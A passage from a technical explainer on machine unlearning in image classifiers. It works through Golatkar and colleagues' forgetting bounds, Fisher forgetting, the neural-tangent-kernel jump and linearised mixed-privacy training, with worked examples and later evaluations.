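$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}_s\|h(\theta_s)-\theta'_s\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A better correction or more noise lowers the bound, but the noise helps only along the line between the corrected and retrained weights.

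If training is unstable, the bound can be very large even when deleting an example doesn't change the distribution of outcomes. In the earlier toy case, a deletion flips every run between left and right. If the two endings are at $-1$ and $+1$ and the added noise has $\sigma=0.1$, each same-seed pair is 2 apart, so the bound is $2^2/(2\times0.01)=200$ nats. The true divergence is zero, because half of the runs end on each side with or without the example.

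Even rare changes of basin loosen the bound. In the earlier loss with two basins, a deletion changed which basin a run ended in only about once in 2,000 runs. After a Newton update and the same noise, those runs contribute 0.1 nats to the bound, while the true divergence is about 0.0000005 nats.

Networks trained from scratch are probably closer to the first case. If deleting an example disrupts a run about as much as a new seed does, same-seed pairs end up about as far apart as unrelated runs, and the bound mainly measures how much runs vary with the seed. The proof would also work with other ways of pairing the runs. In the toy case, pairing each original run with a retrained run that ended on the same side would bring the bound down to zero. For a deep network, though, finding good pairs would mean training a great many models.

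### Rewinding a quadratic loss

Golatkar and colleagues derive their correction from a case where they can calculate the retrained weights exactly. Suppose that the full loss $L$ and the retained loss $L'$ are both quadratic, with Hessians $A$ and $B$, and that training moves the weights continuously downhill for a time $t$. Let $d=A^{-1}\nabla L(\theta)$ be the displacement of the trained weights from the minimum of the full loss, and $d_r=B^{-1}\nabla L'(\theta)$ their displacement from the minimum of the retained loss. The correction is

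$$h(\theta)=\theta-d_r+e^{-Bt}\big(e^{At}d+d_r-d\big).$$

(The paper states this formula with the sign of $d_r-d$ reversed, but its proof gives the version above.)

The formula reverses training and then repeats it on the retain set alone. Training on the full data shrank the displacement from the minimum by a factor of $e^{-At}$, so multiplying by $e^{At}$ recovers the starting weights. Adding $d_r-d$ gives their position relative to the retained minimum, and multiplying by $e^{-Bt}$ applies the retraining.

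In the averaging example, half a unit of training from $w=0$ ended at about 4.32, 0.68 below the minimum at 5. The full loss has curvature 4, so rewinding multiplies this gap by $e^2\approx7.39$, which widens it to 5 and returns $w$ to 0. The retained loss has its minimum at 4 and curvature 3, so training forward from 0 multiplies the gap of 4 by $e^{-1.5}$, which reduces it to 0.89. Training therefore ends at 3.11, the same result as retraining.

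After long training, the formula becomes the Newton update $\theta-B^{-1}\nabla L'(\theta)$.

Rewinding enlarges errors. With a curvature of 1 and $t=20$, it multiplies any deviation from the assumed path by nearly 500 million, and the forward part cancels this growth only to the extent that the two Hessians agree. Golatkar and colleagues warn that the product can diverge if real training doesn't follow the assumptions, and they cap it in practice.

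They tested the full formula on low-dimensional logistic regression, with the goal of forgetting one of the two clusters that made up a class. The loss wasn't quadratic, and they trained with ordinary SGD in batches of ten, stopping before it converged. With so few weights, they could train with 100 different seeds and estimate both distributions directly, without the local bound. After scrubbing, the distributions overlapped almost completely, with less than 1 nat remaining. The terms that depend on $t$ were essential because training had stopped early.

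### Adding noise without moving the weights

Since no correction will be exact for a real network, noise has to cover the error. Golatkar and colleagues work out how much to add in each direction. Take a direction with curvature $b$, where the correction misses by a random error of variance $\sigma_h^2$, and add noise of variance $v$. The noise raises the retained loss by $bv/2$, while the error contributes $\sigma_h^2/(2v)$ to the divergence. The total cost,

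$$\frac{bv}{2}+\lambda\frac{\sigma_h^2}{2v},$$

is lowest at $v=\sqrt{\lambda\sigma_h^2/b}$. Flat directions should therefore get more noise. If the curvature is 10,000 times lower, the standard deviation of the noise should be ten times higher.

For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which they build from products of the network's gradients and which never has negative eigenvalues. The full matrix is too large to store, so they keep only its diagonal, one number per weight. The diagonal turned out to be too crude for a Newton update but good enough for setting the noise, so they left the update out. The result is Fisher forgetting:

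$$U(\theta)=\theta+(\lambda\sigma_h^2)^{1/4}\,G^{-1/4}\,n,$$

where $G$ is the diagonal Fisher matrix and $n$ is standard Gaussian noise. (In their experiments, $G^{-1/2}$ worked better than $G^{-1/4}$, which makes the noise even more uneven.) They also tried variational forgetting, which searches directly for the largest noise that the retained loss can tolerate. It doesn't shift the weights either.

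Fisher forgetting takes the forget set into account only by leaving it out of the data used to compute $G$. This makes some sense for forgetting a whole class, because weights that matter only for that class have little effect on the retained loss and so get heavy noise. It makes less sense for forgetting 100 photographs from a class, because many of the same weights matter for the other photographs in that class. The noise then has to hide the entire difference between the original and retrained weights without harming performance on the retained images. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the original and retrained weights already being close.

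### A shared start from pre-training

They also acknowledge that training a large network for many epochs may not be stable, so they use pre-training. All runs then start from the same pre-trained weights and train more briefly, which gives them less time to drift apart. Runs with the same seed would share their starting weights anyway, so for those pairs the benefit has to come from the location of those weights and the shorter training. Later experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest that this location matters a lot, although more pre-training didn't always make their networks more stable.

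Golatkar and colleagues pre-trained a network on CIFAR-100 for 30 epochs, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs at a tenth of the learning rate. They used no augmentation. To get the retrained model, they replaced the deleted images with others, which avoids reshuffling the remaining batches. They repeated the experiment on photographs of celebrities, pre-training on 100 people and fine-tuning on ten others.

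The drawback of this stability is that the bound doesn't cover anything the network learned in pre-training. The original and retrained models both start from weights shaped by the pre-training data, so any trace of that data appears in both and adds nothing to the divergence between them. A photograph from the pre-training set could remain fully memorised even if the divergence were zero. Golatkar and colleagues therefore require that the forget set and the pre-training data share no examples. A company that fine-tunes a public model on its customers' photographs can meet this condition if the public model never trained on them. The company that trained the public model can't use the method to remove a photograph it used in pre-training.

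### Forgetting 100 photographs

In the main test on CIFAR-10, the forget set was 100 images from one class. The original network classified all of them correctly. A network retrained without them misclassified some, as it would with any new images, and a network that has successfully forgotten them should misclassify about as many. The original network still had 0% error on the forget set after further training on the retained images.

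The table compares Fisher forgetting with retraining on two networks, a small convolutional network called All-CNN and a reduced version of ResNet-18.

| Network | Forget-set error, retrained | Forget-set error, Fisher | Retain-set error, retrained | Retain-set error, Fisher | Local forgetting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN | 19.3% | 23.3% | 0% | 8.0% | 33,400 nats |
| ResNet-18, reduced | 25.2% | 16.0% | 0% | 7.6% | 46,000 nats |

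On All-CNN, the error on the forget set was four percentage points from the target. This may partly be luck, since the error on ResNet was nine points too low, and an earlier version of the paper gives 9% against a target of 14% for what seems to be the same All-CNN experiment. The damage to the retained images was more consistent. If the retain set was the rest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an error of 8.0% means that the network misclassified about 4,000 of them after being made to forget 100.

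A matching error rate is weak evidence of forgetting. Golatkar and colleagues show this by giving the images to be forgotten random labels and continuing training. In the earlier version of the All-CNN experiment, this produced an error of 12% on the forget set, closer to the target than Fisher forgetting came. But the network's predictions for those images became unnaturally uncertain, which made the images easier for an attacker to identify. They call this a Streisand effect, because trying to hide the images drew attention to them. The network also relearned the images quickly, which suggests that much of the information was still in its weights.

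How much an attacker finds also depends on the attack. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) compares two ways of guessing whether an image was in the forget set or had never been in the training data. The simpler attack fits a single classifier to the losses of the model under attack. The other, U-LiRA, trains separate "shadow" models to learn what outputs to expect. U-LiRA generally did better, even though the simpler attack has the advantage of being trained on the model under attack, so a network that passes a basic test can still fail a more careful one.

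### What a bound of 33,400 nats guarantees

A bound on the divergence applies to all such tests, but at 33,400 nats it is so loose that an attacker could still be right practically every time.

If averaged over possible forget sets, the bound can also be read as a limit on how much information about the forget set an attacker could extract. That limit, 33,400 nats, is about 48,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes, roughly the size of two uncompressed CIFAR-10 images. Specifying which 100 of the 50,000 training images were deleted takes only about 720 nats.

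The figure of 33,400 nats describes an attacker who knows the seed, and doesn't mean that this much information remained in the network. If the figure came entirely from the distance between the two networks, their noise clouds would be about 258 standard deviations apart. For an attacker without the seed, the true divergence could be far smaller, as in the toy case with two endings.

Part of the figure may come from a difference in noise levels rather than from distance. Golatkar and colleagues calculate the noise separately for the original and the retrained network, and any difference between the two adds to the divergence. If the variances differ by 10%, each weight adds about 0.002 nats, so a million weights add more than 2,000.

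The number of seeds matters too, because the local forgetting bound is an average over seeds, and the value for one seed isn't a bound. Golatkar and colleagues state in the appendix that they used a single seed to compute it, but they describe the figures in their results table as averages over three. For ResNet they report an average of 46,000 nats with a standard deviation of 19,300, so a single seed could give a very misleading figure.

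They argue that the bound can serve as a certificate of forgetting, and that some users may accept leftover information in exchange for accuracy. But calculating the bound requires the retrained weights for the same seed, and anyone who has those no longer needs to scrub the original network. One could calculate it for a few trial deletions and hope that later ones behave similarly. That is useful for comparing methods but doesn't certify any particular deletion. Larger deletions also leave more information to hide. For ResNet on CIFAR-10, forgetting a whole class raised the bound from 46,000 to about 235,000 nats.

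### A flat path between distant weights

Golatkar and colleagues claim in the appendix that pre-training greatly improves the bound and say they will show this, but no figures follow. They pre-trained every deep network in their experiments, so they have no bound for a network without pre-training to compare with.

In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) tested Fisher forgetting without pre-training. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, then removed half of one class. Accuracy on the retained images was 92.7%, compared with 99.96% after retraining, and accuracy on new images was 88.8%, compared with 94.8%. The loss of about seven points on retained images is similar to what Golatkar and colleagues found with pre-training. This gives no sign that pre-training helps much, but it can't rule out a benefit, because the two studies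 used different data and may have used different amounts of noise. Hsu and colleagues also note that the method takes too much computation to be practical for large models.

The original paper's best evidence for pre-training is a plot of the loss on the retained images along the straight line between the original and retrained weights. The loss was convex and almost flat along this line, so there was no barrier between the two networks. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that noise along this line could hide the difference between the networks without harming performance on the retained images, and that this justifies their method.

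This is good evidence that the two networks shared a basin, but the bound depends on the distance between them. In the fine-tuning experiments of Kwok and colleagues, copies with no barrier between them still ended up about 39 apart. Lowering the bound to 0.02 nats at that distance would require noise with a standard deviation of nearly 200. That is far larger than a typical network weight, so adding such noise to every weight would destroy the model.

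Adding the noise only along the flat line might be harmless, but its standard deviation would still have to be five times the distance between the networks. The plot extends only one and a half times that distance beyond the retrained weights, so it doesn't show whether the loss stays low far enough out. Finding the line also requires knowing the retrained weights. Fisher forgetting instead uses the curvature to estimate which directions noise can be added in with little harm, and these may not be the directions in which the two networks differ.

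In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) fine-tuned pre-trained networks on 500 images and then tried to make them forget 25 of those images. Fisher forgetting, their earlier method, again caused high error on the retained images, which they attribute to the large distance between the original and retrained weights. Their new method first estimates the weights that retraining would have produced and moves the network's weights toward them, so it needs less noise.

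## Computing the retrained weights with a neural tangent kernel

Golatkar and colleagues estimated the weights that retraining would have produced by using a simpler model, whose retrained weights can be computed with a formula. Fine-tuning usually changes a pre-trained network's weights only slightly, and a smooth function is nearly linear over small changes, so the network's output is roughly a linear function of the change in its weights. They calculated how deleting data would change the trained weights if the output were exactly linear, then applied that change to the real network.

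### A network that is linear in its weights

Write $w_0$ for the pre-trained weights and $f_0(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$ at those weights. The linearised network is

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x;w)=f_0(x)+\nabla f_0(x)\,(w-w_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f_0(x)$ lists how much a small change in each weight would change the output. It is a complicated function of the image $x$, but it does not depend on $w$. The model is therefore an ordinary linear regression whose features are the millions of entries in each image's gradient.

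Stack the gradients of all training examples as the rows of a matrix $J$, and let $f$ and $Y$ be the vectors of outputs and targets. With the squared loss $\tfrac12\|f-Y\|^2$ and very small steps, training follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta J^{T}(f-Y),\qquad \frac{df}{dt}=-\eta\,\Theta\,(f-Y),\qquad \Theta=JJ^{T}.$$

The matrix $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Each entry is the inner product of two examples' gradients, which determines how much training on one example changes the output for the other. If the two gradients are at right angles, training on one example has no effect on the output for the other.

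Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in 2018 for infinitely wide networks, where it stays constant during training and the linear model is exact. Golatkar and colleagues rely instead on the weights staying close to $w_0$ during fine-tuning, so they don't need infinite width.

Every training step moves the weights along some combination of the rows of $J$, so the total change must have the form $J^{T}a$. If $\Theta$ is invertible, training continues until the outputs match the targets, which requires $\Theta a=Y-f_0$. The end point is therefore

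$$w=w_0+J^{T}\Theta^{-1}(Y-f_0).$$

A network with more weights than training outputs can fit its data perfectly in infinitely many ways. Training the linear model from $w_0$ finds the perfect fit closest to $w_0$, because it never moves the weights at right angles to all the gradients. If the learning rate is small enough for training to converge, the order of the examples doesn't affect this end point, so all seeds lead to the same weights.

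### The jump to the retrained weights

Let the subscripts $r$ and $f$ mark the retain set and the forget set, and let $R=Y-f_0$ be what training has to add to the starting outputs. Retraining ends at

$$w_r=w_0+J_r^{T}\Theta_{rr}^{-1}R_r.$$

The model trained on everything has the form $w=w_0+J_r^{T}a_r+J_f^{T}a_f$, and it fits both sets:

$$\Theta_{rr}a_r+\Theta_{rf}a_f=R_r,\qquad \Theta_{rf}^{T}a_r+\Theta_{ff}a_f=R_f.$$

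Solving the first equation for $a_r$ and inserting the result into the second gives $a_f=MV$, with

$$M=\big(\Theta_{ff}-\Theta_{rf}^{T}\Theta_{rr}^{-1}\Theta_{rf}\big)^{-1},\qquad V=R_f-\Theta_{rf}^{T}\Theta_{rr}^{-1}R_r.$$

Subtracting one end point from the other then gives the jump:

$$w_r=w-P\,J_f^{T}MV,\qquad P=I-J_r^{T}\Theta_{rr}^{-1}J_r.$$

The term $\Theta_{rf}^{T}\Theta_{rr}^{-1}R_r$ is the amount by which training on the retained data alone changes the outputs on the deleted examples. The leftover target $V$ is therefore the difference between the deleted examples' labels and the retrained model's predictions for them. If the retrained model would predict a deleted photograph's label perfectly, $V$ is zero and the weights do not change.

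$M$ gives the distance the full model had to move along each deleted gradient to produce these leftovers. This distance is large when a deleted example's gradient is almost the same as those of retained examples but its label disagrees with theirs, as with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair" among many similar cats. The full model could then fit the odd label only by moving far along the small part of the example's gradient that is independent of the retained ones.

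The projection $P$ removes every component of the deleted gradients that lies along retained gradients, so the jump does not change the linear model's outputs on the retained examples.

Golatkar and colleagues print the formula with plus signs before the jump and inside $V$, where the derivation above gives minus signs. Their proof starts with $f_0-Y$ instead of $Y-f_0$, which would move the linear model away from its labels. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-NTK*, and Hsu and colleagues reprint the formula with the same signs. These may be only misprints, since Hsu and colleagues ran Golatkar and colleagues' code, which may not contain the mistake.

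Because $P$ cancels everything along the retained gradients, the jump's term $PJ_f^{T}MV$ simplifies to $P(w-w_0)$. The jump therefore removes the part of the weight change since pre-training that lies outside the span of the retained gradients.

### An example in which the Newton update does nothing

Take a linear model with two weights that starts at $(0,0)$ and initially outputs zero on every example. The retained example has gradient $(1,0)$ and target 1, so fitting it requires $w_1=1$. The deleted example has gradient $(1,1)$ and target 3, so fitting it requires $w_1+w_2=3$. Training on both examples ends at $(1,2)$. Training on the retained example alone ends at $(1,0)$, because that example's gradient is zero in $w_2$.

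A Newton update starts at $(1,2)$ and uses the retained loss $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$. Its gradient there is zero, and its Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has no inverse. A pseudoinverse or damping makes the calculation possible, but any matrix times a zero gradient is zero, so the weights stay at $(1,2)$.

For the kernel jump, $\Theta_{rr}=1$, $\Theta_{rf}=1$ and $\Theta_{ff}=2$. The leftover target is $V=3-1=2$, because the retrained model would predict 1 for the deleted example. The reweighting is $M=1/(2-1)=1$, and the projection turns the deleted gradient $(1,1)$ into $(0,1)$. The jump subtracts $(0,2)$ from the weights, which gives the retrained weights, $(1,0)$. With the signs as printed, it would add $(0,4)$ and give $(1,6)$.

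The retained loss is flat along $w_2$, so it doesn't determine what value $w_2$ should take. The kernel formula computes that value using the starting point.

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove a general version of the Newton failure. If a model fits all its training data perfectly and perfect fits minimise the loss, then the loss gradient is zero on the retained data and on the deleted data. Any one-step method that multiplies these gradients by some matrix and adds noise will therefore only add noise. This includes influence functions and a step of gradient ascent on the forget set. (Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, whose gradient gets small but never quite reaches zero, so for them the theorem holds only approximately.)

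Block and colleagues solve the problem of flat directions by redefining the goal as the simplest model that fits the retained data, for example the one with the smallest weights. This target doesn't depend on the training path. For a linear model, they reach it exactly by moving the weights at right angles to the retained gradients until the weights are as small as possible. In the example above, this gives the same move, from $(1,2)$ to $(1,0)$. The two approaches agree for a linear model trained from zero, because gradient descent itself then finds the smallest solution. From any other start, the simplest model and the retrained model generally differ, and for a deep network, SGD might not have reached the smallest solution.

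Weight decay also removes the flat directions. If training penalizes the squared distance from $w_0$, the retained loss of the linear model has a single minimum, which a Newton update reaches in one step. The kernel formula, with the penalty added to $\Theta$, gives the same weights. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) therefore classes kernel unlearning as a Newton step that is equivalent to exact retraining within the linear model.

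Golatkar and colleagues used such a penalty in all their experiments, so the Newton update wouldn't have failed completely there. The kernel's main advantage was a smaller calculation. A full Newton update inverts a matrix with one row per weight, whereas the kernel matrix has one row per training output. For a network with 8 million weights and 500 training images in five classes, that is 2,500 rows instead of 8 million.

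### Applying the jump to a network trained by SGD

Golatkar and colleagues made several adjustments to bring real fine-tuning closer to the linear model. They used weight decay that pulled the weights toward their pre-trained values instead of zero, and they froze the running averages in the normalisation layers. For cross-entropy loss, the theory requires an extra matrix that describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, but leaving it out worked better. Computing the gradients at the trained weights instead of at $w_0$ also gave a better direction for the jump, although this would make no difference if the network were truly linear.

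The linear model predicted the direction of training well, but it usually stopped short of where SGD ended. Golatkar and colleagues suspect that continuous training and SGD's discrete steps are hard to match. They corrected the length of the jump with what they call the isosceles trapezium trick. The two end points of linear training, with and without the forget set, form the short parallel side of a trapezium. The weights that SGD found on the full data are a third corner. Symmetry then fixes the fourth corner, which serves as the estimate of the retrained weights. The jump has length

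$$\|w_r^{\text{lin}}-w^{\text{lin}}\|+2\sin\alpha\,\|w^{\text{lin}}-w\|,$$

where $w$ now stands for the weights that SGD found, $w^{\text{lin}}$ and $w_r^{\text{lin}}$ are the linear end points, and $\alpha$ is the angle by which the sloping sides lean outwards. If the linear end points are 2 apart and SGD ended at a distance of 1 from its linear counterpart, with a lean of 30°, the jump has length $2+2\times\tfrac12\times1=3$. Its direction stays the same.

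The trick assumes that SGD departs from the linear model symmetrically with and without the forget set. This is plausible for a small deletion, but Golatkar and colleagues don't prove it. The formula is exact for the linear model, but the update applied to the real network is a rescaled estimate.

The method then adds the same kind of noise as Fisher forgetting to cover the remaining error. The noise has covariance $\lambda F^{-1}$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix computed on the retained data at the new weights.

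The method seems better suited to matching the distribution of retrained models than to recovering the weights of one particular run. In the linear model the two goals are the same because every seed ends at the same weights. Real fine-tuning runs end at different weights, even when they start from the same pre-trained ones. The kernel calculation doesn't follow the batches of any particular run, so it can't predict exactly where that run would have ended without the deleted examples. But if deleting the examples shifts all the fine-tuned weights by about the same amount, without changing the shape of their distribution, then applying this shift to every model would give nearly the right distribution, even though almost no model would match the one retrained with the same seed.

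### Why outputs reveal less than weights

Many companies let customers use a model over the internet without giving them its weights. In addition to their earlier limit for an attacker who has the weights, Golatkar and colleagues therefore derived one for an attacker who sees only the outputs for a certain set of queries. If the unlearned and retrained models receive noise with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the limits for a single seed are

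$$\tfrac12\,\Delta w^{T}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta w \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta f^{T}\big(G\Sigma G^{T}\big)^{-1}\Delta f,$$

where $\Delta w$ is the difference in weights before the noise, $\Delta f$ is the difference in outputs on the queries, and $G$ contains the gradients of those outputs. The formula for outputs assumes that the noise is small enough for the network to respond linearly.

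The earlier example shows how much the limits for the weights and the outputs can differ. Suppose an unlearning method leaves the model at $(1,2)$, as the Newton update does, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight. The retrained weights are $(1,0)$, so the limit for the weights is $2^2/(2\times0.01)=200$ nats. An attacker who queries the retained example learns nothing, because both models output 1 with the same noise. Querying the deleted example gives outputs of 3 and 1, with a noise variance of 0.02, so the limit is 100 nats. For a query designed to have gradient $(0,1)$, the limit would be 200 nats, the same as for the weights.

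The weights of a deep network can move in many directions without changing its outputs on ordinary images. A large $\Delta w$ along these directions counts fully toward the first limit but hardly at all toward the second. Mismatched noise also matters less to the second limit. The 10% difference in variance that added thousands of nats for a whole network adds only about 0.01 nats for one query to a model with five outputs.

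In Golatkar and colleagues' experiments, the limit for one query was far below that for the weights at the same accuracy. Querying with images from the forget set revealed more than querying with other images. The protection weakens as the attacker makes more queries, and they leave open whether unlimited queries would reveal as much as the weights.

A small limit for outputs is useful to a company that controls access to its model, but it falls short of exact unlearning and stops applying if the weights leak. Like the limit for weights, it requires the network retrained with the same seed, so it can't certify a deletion in practice.

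### Forgetting 25 images out of 500

The main tests used small versions of CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. Each had 500 training images, 100 from each of five classes, and the forget set was 25 random images from one class. Golatkar and colleagues pre-trained All-CNN and ResNet-18 on 100 other classes, then fine-tuned all the weights until the training error was zero. They ran each experiment three times and repeated the experiments on TinyImageNet.

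The experiments compared the kernel jump with retraining, Fisher forgetting, and further fine-tuning on the retained images. In all of these settings, the kernel jump matched the retrained networks' error on deleted, retained and new images to within the variation between runs. Fisher forgetting came close only on the deleted images. Further fine-tuning caused very little forgetting.

To measure relearning time, they fine-tuned each unlearned network on the full dataset and counted the epochs until its loss on the forget set fell to the original network's level. The kernel jump came closest to retraining on this measure too. For the membership attack, they trained a classifier to tell training images from new ones by how uncertain the network's predictions were, then applied it to the deleted images. The attack did about as well against the kernel jump as against retrained networks, while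 Fisher forgetting may have made the deleted images stand out.

They also measured the network's outputs at points along the jump. On the deleted images, the difference from the retrained network's outputs shrank steadily all the way to the end of the jump. On the retained images, it started small and hardly changed. So the length of the jump was about right, as well as its direction, at least judging by the outputs.

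With 25 deleted images, one image changes the error by four percentage points, and three runs give little information about a distribution. The tests are therefore good evidence that the jump brings a network's behaviour close to a retrained network's, but much weaker evidence that it brings the weights close.

The datasets were small because the method needs so much memory. The kernel has one row for each output on each retained image, so its memory grows with the square of the number of images and the square of the number of classes. For 475 retained images and five classes, the matrix takes up about 23 megabytes. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ten classes, it would take up about a terabyte. The gradients also have to be stored, and even for the 475 images there are 2,375 of them with 8 million numbers each, which fill about 76 gigabytes. Golatkar and colleagues suggest computing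 the projection piece by piece, but they didn't try it.

### Larger models and later evaluations

Li and colleagues reduced the computation by fine-tuning and unlearning only 0.05% to 4.88% of each network's parameters, either in its normalisation layers or in a few added inputs called prompts. This let them apply the jump to a vision transformer with 88 million parameters and, in other tests, to datasets of 5,000 images. The kernel's size still grows with the square of the number of images.

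The researchers removed a whole class each time and described the results as comparable to retraining. That was true of one vision transformer, which scored 64.0% on new images, compared with 64.7% after retraining. The transformer with 88 million parameters scored 23.3%, compared with 30.3% after retraining, and even ordinary fine-tuning had given that model poor accuracy. An image network called MobileNetV2, trained on 500 images per class, scored 80.8% on its retained images, compared with 85.3% after retraining. Accuracy on the deleted class fell to zero in nearly every case, but giving the deleted images random labels had the same effect, so this part of the test was easy to pass.

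Hsu and colleagues tested the full method in 2026, in the experiment where Fisher forgetting damaged the retained images. The forget set was again 100 images, half of one class. The table also includes a Newton update on the network's last layer.

| Network | Error on deleted images | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on new images | Deleted images that an attack takes for new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
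| Original | 0% | 99.9% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Retrained | 8.3% | 100.0% | 94.8% | 27.0% |
| Kernel jump | 7.0% | 99.9% | 95.4% | 16.0% |
| Fisher forgetting | 12.7% | 92.7% | 88.8% | 47.3% |
| Newton update, last layer | 14.0% | 99.6% | 91.8% | 58.2% |

Averaged over the four measures, the kernel jump was 3.2 percentage points from retraining, compared with 9.5 for Fisher forgetting and 2.6 for Hsu and colleagues' own method. The kernel jump was much further from retraining in the last column, where the attack still recognised 84% of the deleted images as training data, compared with 73% for the retrained network and 95% for the original. By this measure, the jump covered only about half the distance from the original network to the retrained one.

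Hsu and colleagues also added slight random noise to the deleted images and found that the unlearned network still classified them correctly more often than the retrained one did. They attribute this to higher-order effects that a linear approximation leaves out.

Their main text describes training from scratch, but their appendix describes pre-training the network on all of CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuning it on the 1,000 images. The 95% accuracy on new images fits the appendix much better. If so, the deleted images were probably in the pre-training data, and even the "retrained" network had seen them. The experiments would then have tested the kernel jump and Fisher forgetting only on networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights.

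When the same researchers deleted the whole class, accuracy after the kernel jump fell to 25% on both retained and new images, no better than guessing among the four remaining classes. Retraining gave 99.8% on retained images and 93.3% on new ones. The jump probably failed because deleting a fifth of the data requires too large a change in the weights for the linear approximation, although Hsu and colleagues don't investigate this. Li and colleagues deleted whole classes without such a collapse, perhaps because they changed so few parameters.

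In *On Unlearning for Time-Series Forecasting*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) use an NTK model of the retained data to predict a retrained forecasting network's outputs for the deleted periods, rather than its weights. They then fine-tune the original network toward those predictions. They call the gap between the kernel's predictions and a trained network's substantial, and train a second model to correct for it.

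On air-quality data, the original network's forecasts for the deleted periods differed from a retrained network's by 6.6%. Fine-tuning toward the uncorrected kernel predictions reduced this difference to 5.2%, and adding the correction reduced it to 4.6%. For road traffic, the three figures were 15.6%, 11.4% and 9.9%. The uncorrected predictions accounted for most of the improvement on both datasets, but much of the original difference remained. Some of it may be unavoidable, because two networks retrained with different seeds would also disagree. Shi and colleagues average their kernel predictions over several random starting points, so these estimate the average forecast of retrained networks, not the forecast from any single run.

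These results agree with the conclusion of *Loss is Not Behavior* that the error of kernel unlearning depends on how far the real network departs from its linear approximation. For language models, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper limit on that departure and uses regularisation to keep fine-tuning nearly linear, much as Golatkar and colleagues did by pulling the weights toward their pre-trained values. That would make the jump more accurate, but the size of the kernel would still be a problem. A language model has an output for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, so the full kernel for a text of 1,000 words would need about 10 petabytes. Any practical version would have to approximate the kernel, which would add further error.

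## Training a linearised network from the start

Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, avoided the kernel jump's approximation error by fine-tuning the linearised network itself and using it as the finished model. The formula therefore no longer had to approximate a non-linear network.

With squared loss and a penalty on large weights, fine-tuning then becomes a strongly convex problem with a single minimum. If training reaches that minimum, matching one run is the same task as matching the distribution of runs, and this holds for the deployed model itself as well as for an approximation of it. The retrained model is now a linearised network trained on the retain set, so what a non-linear network would have done no longer matters. This is legitimate because unlearning is defined relative to a training procedure, and a company can choose its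 procedure. However, a linearised network may be less accurate.

### Core data and user data

Golatkar and colleagues divide the training data in two. Nobody will ask to delete the core data, which might be a public dataset such as ImageNet. The user data may have to go. They first train a network on the core data in the ordinary way, which gives the core weights $w_c$. The finished model is

$$f(x)=f_{w_c}(x)+\nabla f_{w_c}(x)\,w_u,$$

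where the user weights $w_u$ start at zero and minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|f_{w_c}(x_i)+\nabla f_{w_c}(x_i)\,w_u-y_i\big\|^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w_u\|^2$$

on the user data. The core weights stay fixed during this phase, so only $w_u$ contains information about the user data. Deleting all of it is therefore trivial: setting $w_u$ to zero leaves the core network exactly as it was.

A modified forward pass computes the product $\nabla f_{w_c}(x)\,w_u$ without a separate gradient calculation for each image. This takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary forward pass, and Golatkar and colleagues reduced it by linearising only the last layers.

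### Solving for the removal step

To delete part of the user data, the method subtracts $H^{-1}g$ from the user weights, where $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of the retained loss. This is the Newton update, and on a quadratic loss it lands exactly on the retained minimum. But for ten million weights $H$ would fill about 400 terabytes. Golatkar and colleagues instead look for the vector $v$ that minimises

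$$\tfrac12 v^{T}Hv-g^{T}v.$$

The gradient of this expression is $Hv-g$, so the expression is minimised at $v=H^{-1}g$. Evaluating the expression requires only products of the form $\nabla f_{w_c}(x)\,v$, which the modified forward pass computes. The method computes $g$ once on the whole retain set, runs SGD on $v$, subtracts the result from $w_u$ and adds Gaussian noise to mask the remaining error.

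Estimating $g$ from random batches as well would amount to fine-tuning on the retain set. Fine-tuning caused very little forgetting in non-linear networks, but it works here because the linearised network has only one minimum. It was less accurate for the same number of steps, however.

However, some methods don't unlearn exactly even when the loss is convex. Many popular methods minimise the retained loss minus some multiple of the loss on the forget set, and *Loss is Not Behavior* derives the error this causes in linear regression. For example, a model that learns the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8 should give 4 after the 8 is deleted. Minimising the retained loss minus the deleted example's loss gives 2, because it pushes the model away from the 8 instead of just removing the 8's influence.

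An approximate solver leaves a different kind of error. In the earlier linear model with two weights, training on both examples ended at $(1,2)$ and retraining ended at $(1,0)$. A small penalty of $\mu=0.001$ hardly changes either result. The retained example doesn't depend on $w_2$, so only the penalty moves $w_2$ back to zero. An exact solver sets $w_2$ to zero, but plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.9999 at each step, so after 1,000 steps it is still about 1.81. With a penalty ten times as strong, it would be about 0.7. The prediction for the retained example stays accurate throughout, so checking it wouldn't reveal the error.

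When training stops also matters. The removal step moves the weights towards the minimum, but retraining with SGD for a fixed number of epochs usually stops a little short of it. Early stopping had the same effect in Benarroch and colleagues' depth-estimation experiment, where it made the Newton certificate useless even for a linear model on frozen features.

Golatkar and colleagues prove a bound that takes these errors into account. After any number of deletion requests of equal size, the information left in the weights about the deleted data is at most

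$$\frac{\gamma^{\tau}c_0\left(c_1\dfrac{r^2}{\sigma^2}+d\right)+\dfrac{c_2}{b\,\sigma^2}}{1-(1+\alpha)\gamma^{\tau}},\qquad \gamma=1-\frac{\mu^2}{\beta^2}.$$

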